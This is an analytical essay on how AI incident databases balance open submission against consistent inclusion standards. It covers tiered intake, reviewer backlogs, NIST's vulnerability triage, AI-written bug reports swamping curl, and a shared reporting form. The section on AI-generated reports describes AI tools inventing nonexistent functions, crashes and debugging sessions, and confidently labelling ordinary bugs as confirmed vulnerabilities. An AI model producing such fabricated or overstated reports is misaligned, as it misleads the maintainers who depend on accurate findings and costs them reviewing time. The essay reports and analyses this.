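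Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when two periods are compared. This is right in principle, but the AIID's biases have not been constant. The editing team has shrunk since 2023, and the guide changed substantially in October 2026. Comparing two neighbouring quarters under the same rules is therefore much more reliable than comparing 2022 with 2026.

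Some questions don't need a measure of exposure. Allmendinger and colleagues asked whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that later appeared in the databases, so the recorded incidents were the right denominator. When they sorted risks into 24 types, 50% of the 1,901 incidents involved a type that the company had never disclosed. The share fell to 42% with seven broad domains, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counted. They publish all three figures, so readers can judge how much the finding depends on the categories.

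Ranking companies by their number of entries is the most tempting way to misuse the counts. Suppose one company has 40 entries and a billion users, and a rival has four entries and 10 million users. The rival has ten times as many entries per user. Even that comparison would probably understate the rival's relative failure rate, because journalists are more likely to report the famous company's failures.

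## Can a database stay open to everyone and still apply one standard?

Opening a database to everyone brings in reports of harms that its own staff would never have found, along with rumours, duplicates and advertisements. Editors can keep out the bad submissions by requiring more evidence, but then they also turn away genuine cases from people who can't supply it.

Openness also takes up editors' time. A web form lets anyone submit, but editors have to read the submissions, and a written standard does little good if they are too busy to apply it.

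### A strict gate and a loose gate

Suppose a database receives 1,000 submissions, of which 300 deserve an entry. Under a strict rule, editors might require an official document or two independent sources, and accept 60% of the deserving submissions and 2% of the other 700. Under a loose rule, they might require one plausible source, and accept 95% of the deserving submissions and 20% of the others.

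| | Strict gate | Loose gate |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving submissions accepted | 180 | 285 |
| Undeserving submissions accepted | 14 | 140 |
| Total entries | 194 | 425 |
| Deserving submissions missed | 120 | 15 |
| Share of entries that belong | 93% | 67% |

Moving from the strict gate to the loose one adds 105 good entries and 126 bad ones. An engineer who wants to know whether a product has ever failed in a certain way would probably accept the bad entries, since she can read the results and discard them. A researcher counting failures would not, nor would someone wrongly accused in one of those entries.

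The database can serve both kinds of reader by using both gates. If the loose gate lets through everything the strict one does, the 194 submissions that pass the strict gate become full entries, and the 231 that pass only the loose gate go into a second, labelled tier. Of those 231, 105 deserve an entry and 126 don't. Editors reject the remaining 575, including 15 that they should have kept. The AIID's issues and ATLAS's maturity labels are also tiers, but they mainly separate what has happened from what might, while the tiers here would sort submissions by the strength of their evidence.

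The tier label helps only people who use it, because anyone who downloads both tiers and ignores the label gets the 425 entries that the loose standard admits, including the errors.

The larger benefit comes later, if editors return to the second tier when more evidence is available. If they eventually promote 80% of its deserving entries and, by mistake, 5% of the others, the top tier grows to about 284 entries, of which 264 belong there. It is still 93% accurate, but it misses 36 deserving cases instead of 120. The second tier gets worse because most of its deserving entries have been promoted. Only 21 of its remaining 141 entries, or 15%, deserve a place, compared with 45% at the start. A database that promotes entries therefore also needs a rule for removing the ones that nobody has managed to confirm, or they will gradually fill its second tier.

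The example assumes that every submission has a right answer, while real editors disagree about borderline cases. It also holds the mix of submissions constant. If that mix changes, the database can become much less reliable even when editors apply the same rules with the same care. For example, if undeserving submissions rise from 700 to 2,700, the strict gate lets in 54 of them, and only 77% of the entries belong in the database. With the loose gate, only 35% do.

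### When submissions outrun the reviewers

Even that calculation assumes somebody reads all 3,000 submissions. If 60 arrive each week and the editors can review only 50, the backlog will reach 520 after a year, and a new submission will wait more than ten weeks for a decision.

Editors with more submissions than they can review could rush, let the queue grow, close the submission form for a while, or start with the submissions that look most important. Prioritizing is often the most sensible choice, but it adds an unwritten test for inclusion. Editors might review a famous company's failure this week but not reach a small clinic's until the news article about it is no longer online.

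NIST faced this problem with the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and made its choice openly. It "enriches" the flaws on the CVE list by adding details such as severity scores and affected products, and it used to aim to do this for every flaw. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Its analysts enriched almost 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

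Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of flaws, which AlgeriaTech's *What NIST actually changed* lists:

- flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, with a target of one business day
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", a category from a presidential order that covers products with, for example, elevated privileges or access to sensitive data.

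The NVD still lists everything else, but with the label "Lowest Priority". NIST also moved its backlog of flaws published before 1 March 2026, which had been building since early 2024, into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular flaw's entry, and it will do so as resources allow.

So the NVD remains open to every flaw on the CVE list but no longer gives each one the same analysis. That seems better than closing the list or letting a random part of it become outdated, because users can see from the label what NIST hasn't done. But NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. A flaw in an AI tool that is popular with start-ups could easily fall outside all three groups until someone exploits it. Users may also take "lowest priority" to mean "harmless", much as some scanning tools ignored the disputed flaw in Ray.

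NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has already given one. This saves work, and a second score may add little precision because expert scores vary so much. But it also makes the scores somewhat less independent, because the submitting organisation is often the company that made the software.

An incident database could divide its work in the same way. Editors could quickly check every submission for scope and duplicates, and spend the time to find court records and company statements only when a case involves death, serious injury or large numbers of people. They would have to clearly label the entries that got only the quick check, or researchers would take the thin research as a sign that the event was minor.

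### Reports that take minutes to write and hours to check

AI has made submissions much cheaper to write but not much cheaper to check. In the October 2026 slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

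The small team behind Stenberg's own project, curl, received a growing number of AI-written reports during 2025 of security flaws that didn't exist. One report he analyzes in his slides blamed a function that was not in the code and described an invented crash and debugging session. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying for reports.

The quality of the reports then recovered. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, reported that 15–16% of them described a real vulnerability, a share as high as before AI or slightly higher. Almost every report now involved AI, and most were very good. But reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, which was already more than double that of earlier years.

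Better reports increased the workload. A maintainer can quickly dismiss an obviously invented report, but a detailed and plausible one takes hours or days to assess, and it may still describe an ordinary bug or one that somebody else has already found with the same tool. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. Most of the reports weren't junk, so a junk filter would not have solved the problem. Since 26 October, curl has required people to file less serious reports in public, partly in the hope that outsiders will help assess them.

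*Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that large technology companies were still complaining in October about floods of poorly researched AI reports. The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 people who write or maintain open-source software. They estimated that about a quarter of the code changes they received were "low quality or AI-generated", and close to a third on projects with more than 50 contributors, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). That category mixes bad work with work that merely involved AI, and the estimates are for code changes, not vulnerability reports. Even with more contributors, maintainers of the larger projects worried more about burnout than about code quality.

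One option is to require submitters to check their findings before sending them. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, AI tools produced thousands of raw findings about six open-source projects. The companies checked these and sent the maintainers only 99 private reports, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has the resources to do this, but a patient who wants to report a mistake in her medical record doesn't. A database that required it of everyone would lose many of the people whose reports it most needs.

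Some AI databases are more exposed to machine-generated submissions than others. The AIID requires a public source, so an editor can catch an invented event by checking the link, although fake news sites may make this harder. Large numbers of real articles about trivial events would be a bigger problem. AVID accepts test results, which software can produce without limit, and its 2026 series already includes 51 entries from one scan of one model. There are no public figures on how many AI-written submissions either database has received.

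### What software can take over

AI can help to review submissions as well as write them. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey already used it to vet the code they received, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. AI risk databases use software at several points, and a mistake does more damage at some than at others.

The OECD's monitor uses software to select cases. The software searches articles from Event Registry, a service that collects news from around the world, and picks out those that describe incidents or hazards involving AI. Nobody has to read through a queue of submissions. The monitor is open in an unusual sense, because a case can get in without anyone proposing it, but only if a news outlet that Event Registry follows has covered it.

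Mistakes in selection are hard to notice because readers never see what the software left out. They are also hard to measure. If the software rejects 10,000 articles and 100 of them describe real incidents, a random check of 200 rejections will find about two, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The monitor seems to have no published error rate for its selection. The closest evidence is about what it included. Mengesha and colleagues found only three separate individual cases among its 77 matches for chatbots and self-harm in 2025.

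MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify incidents that AIID editors have already accepted, assigning them risk categories and severity ratings. A mistake here does less harm because the incident stays in the database with its sources attached, and another researcher can classify it again. MIT doesn't seem to have published an error rate for these labels either. Without one, users can't tell whether a small difference between two categories is real. Users also need to know when the model changes, because a new version might rate the same harm more severely and create a false trend.

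AVID's tool drafts whole submissions from a web address. Reviewers used to be able to spot a careless submission by how it was written, but software can now turn a weak source into a tidy, confidently worded report. A reviewer who starts from the draft may check whether it reads well instead of whether the source supports it.

Deciding whether something belongs on the list at all is a harder job, and computer security has some measured results for it. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl's code and labelled five findings as "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The project's security team agreed with one. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. In a separate batch of 45 AI findings, the team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Across both batches, most of the findings were real faults in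 the code, but few met the definition of a vulnerability. Stenberg describes AI as great at finding bugs but weak at understanding their security context.

The same might well happen with an incident database. Software can easily detect that an article describes an AI system and something bad. An AIID editor also has to decide whether the harm would have happened without the system, which would probably be harder to automate.

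### The AI Incident Database's rules for AI assistance

The AIID lets editors use AI and leaves the decisions to them. Atherton and McGregor warn of "automation bias", the habit of trusting a generated summary or suggestion without checking the source. Their rules cover the mistakes that language models are known to make:

- Editors must open the source before relying on a citation, quotation, date or web address that AI has supplied.
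- They must not assume that an event is missing from the database without searching for it.
- They must separate what the source reports from what they have inferred, and attribute or leave out the inference.
- They must check that each company, victim and system is in the right field.
- They must reread the final title and description against the main source.

AI is already part of the editorial work. Atherton and McGregor disclose that they used generative AI to help research, draft and revise the guide. Their example of a web address that needs tidying contains a ChatGPT tracking tag, which suggests that some links reach the editors through ChatGPT.

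These are good rules, but they limit how much time AI can save. AI may cut the hours editors spend looking for articles and writing descriptions, but they still have to open and read each source. The guide also doesn't require anyone to record which entries AI helped with. With that record, editors could later compare the number of corrections in assisted and unassisted entries, giving the AIID a measured error rate with very little extra work.

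### How Wikipedia lost its newcomers

Software that rejects contributions can also discourage contributors. The best-known study of this is *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013), which examined why the number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked in 2007 and then fell for years.

To test whether later newcomers were worse, the researchers read a sample of newcomers' first edits from different years and separated people who were trying to help from vandals. The share who meant well had held roughly steady since about 2006. But Wikipedia's volunteers had become more likely to reject well-meaning newcomers' first contributions, and newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay.

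As Wikipedia rapidly became popular, vandalism increased, and volunteers built bots and semi-automated tools to deal with it. The tools let one person undo a stranger's edit in seconds. They worked well against vandals but also made it easy to dismiss a beginner's honest mistake without discussing it. Over the same period, the written rules became harder to change, especially for newer editors. Halfaker and colleagues conclude that the measures Wikipedia took to manage its growth helped to stop that growth.

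The study is observational, so it can't show exactly how many editors the stricter controls drove away, because some people whose edits get rejected would have left anyway. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) repeated the parts of the analysis they could on hundreds of smaller wikis outside Wikipedia and found similar results.

How far this applies to AI databases depends on their contributors. A Wikipedia newcomer may go on to edit for years, but somebody who sends the AIID a link to a news story may never have planned to send another, so the database loses less by rejecting it. The security companies that contribute to ATLAS have commercial reasons to continue after a rejection, and academics who suggest their own framework to MIT can publish it even if MIT rejects it.

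On the other hand, the AIID depends on far fewer people than Wikipedia did. 123 named people account for 84% of its submissions, so losing ten of the most active would hurt. It has also recruited editors from its best submitters, so discouraging a newcomer may mean losing a future editor, which matters more now that it has only two editors.

It is also easier for the AIID to be kind to contributors than it was for Wikipedia. Wikipedia had to remove a bad edit immediately because readers could already see it. Readers can't see a submission to an incident database until an editor accepts it, so the editor can be as strict as necessary about the entry and still take a minute to explain the decision. If the editor replies, "This is a real problem, but we need a specific case," the contributor might send a better submission, which is unlikely if the editor says nothing.

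### Different thresholds for different reporters

A database that applies one standard to everybody usually also gives everybody the same threshold for reporting. Older industries often don't. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examine nine American fields, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare, and describe each reporting system by seven choices:

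- whether its goal is to learn from incidents or to hold somebody accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
- how close to actual harm an event must come
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report.

A reporting system meant for learning needs people to admit their own mistakes, and they won't do that if the recipient can fine them. Wei and Heim find that, for this reason, few systems successfully pursue both learning and accountability. America's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975, partly because NASA runs it, doesn't regulate airlines, and removes names from the reports. But a similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies.

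Openness becomes difficult when a database has to decide how much harm an incident must cause to be included. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Accepting only major harm would have excluded nearly all of those reports, but accepting everything could overwhelm a database, particularly if people used it to complain about products they disliked. Other industries often handle this with several systems, in which local or industry bodies collect minor cases and national ones concentrate on severe incidents and those a whole industry can learn from.

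The wording of the threshold also has to suit the person reporting. Several American states exempted encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches, and companies then didn't report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. A rule for companies that would rather not report has to be precise enough to stop them avoiding it. But a long and exact definition may put off volunteers who have something useful to say, so the AIID's advice to submit when in doubt makes sense for the public, though it would be a poor basis for a legal duty.

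This framework suits the AIID and AIAAIC better than AVID or ATLAS, because Wei and Heim leave out security incidents. They also don't assess whether incident reporting is worth its cost. But they fairly criticize the existing databases for having little participation from industry and government, and for entries that often lack the detail engineers would need to prevent a repeat. Stricter inclusion rules would not supply that detail, because often only the company involved has it.

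### One form for many databases

The person who notices a problem may also have to report it several times. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems, run by AI developers, security agencies and databases. (The OECD's was a proposed framework and not yet a public form.) Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. The forms for four of the databases differed a great deal in length:

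| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| AIID | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A long form can also discourage people from reporting. A security team can fill in the 53 fields for ATLAS during working hours, but a member of the public may give up. A short form is easier for that person to complete but leaves the reviewer to find the missing details. When Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, those who send reports wanted fewer questions, while those who receive them wanted more detail.

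FLARE-AI is a reporting form meant to be open to everyone while applying one standard. Reporters first say whether the problem has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form doesn't accept reports of such material and directs people to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow, so somebody reporting an accident doesn't have to describe an attacker. The finished report is a file that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter decides where to send it.

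A researcher who finds a sentence that defeats the safeguards of four chatbots might currently fill in a form for each company and another for AVID. With FLARE-AI, she would describe the problem once and select all five recipients. This matters for openness because people who have to fill in five forms often fill in only one, so some companies never learn about the problem and don't fix it.

Sending several databases the same description doesn't give them a common standard, and isn't meant to. AVID could accept a researcher's discovery as a report, while the AIID would treat it as at most an issue until it harmed somebody. But their decisions would be easier to compare than if they had worked from different descriptions.

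The form could make the shortage of reviewers worse. If 100 people each send a report to five organisations, reviewers have 500 reports to read instead of about 100. Security researchers also warned that reports differing only slightly in wording could flood the system, and suggested catching them with software that compares reports by meaning. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates and reviewing time to future research. When they released FLARE-AI in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

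### Comparing the remedies

A common form mainly helps the person reporting. Other remedies help readers or editors, and each has a different weakness.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main cost | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open intake with strict promotion | Keeps weak cases without mixing them with strong ones | Editors must return to the lower tier | Readers who ignore the label |
| Public log of rejections | Lets outsiders check whether editors are consistent | Could spread false accusations | The backlog |
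| Shared identifiers | Shows when two databases hold the same event | Somebody must decide what counts as the same event | Poor evidence |
| Common form | Saves reporters' time and collects missing details | More reports for each recipient to read | Different inclusion tests |

Open intake with strict promotion is the only one of the four that directly addresses the trade-off between the two gates. It works best if promotion depends on a stated event, such as a second independent source, an admission or an official finding. Editors can then wait for someone to send the missing evidence instead of reconsidering the whole lower tier every few months, and contributors know what to look for. Entries that attract no new evidence within, say, two years could move to an archive, which would stop the lower tier from filling with rumours.

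A log of rejections would let outsiders estimate how many deserving cases a database misses. MIT already publishes one for frameworks, but an incident database would have to be more careful, because a rejected submission may falsely accuse a real person. For each rejection, the log could give only a number, the date and a reason from a short list, such as "no specific event" or "AI involvement not supported". Independent researchers could ask to see the full submissions under a promise of confidentiality. Even this short log might help people get around the rules, but the rules are already public.

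Shared identifiers would save researchers from matching records by hand, as Allmendinger and colleagues had to do with three databases. They would also make disagreements easier to see. If the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD used the same number for a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, a reader could see that one lists it as an incident and another as a hazard. CVE keeps the numbers of rejected records and marks them with a notice, and a shared list of AI incidents could do the same. But harms have less clear boundaries than software flaws. One database may list a propaganda campaign as a single entry while another lists each video separately, so the numbering system would have to show when one event is part of another.

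None of these remedies adds reviewers, and two of them add work. For a database with two editors, the short rejection log is probably the best place to start, because choosing a reason from a list takes seconds once the editor has decided. The database could send that reason to the submitter automatically, so that everyone who is rejected gets a reply. After a year, an outsider could judge a sample of accepted and rejected submissions without knowing the outcomes, and the AIID could replace the invented numbers for the two gates with real ones.
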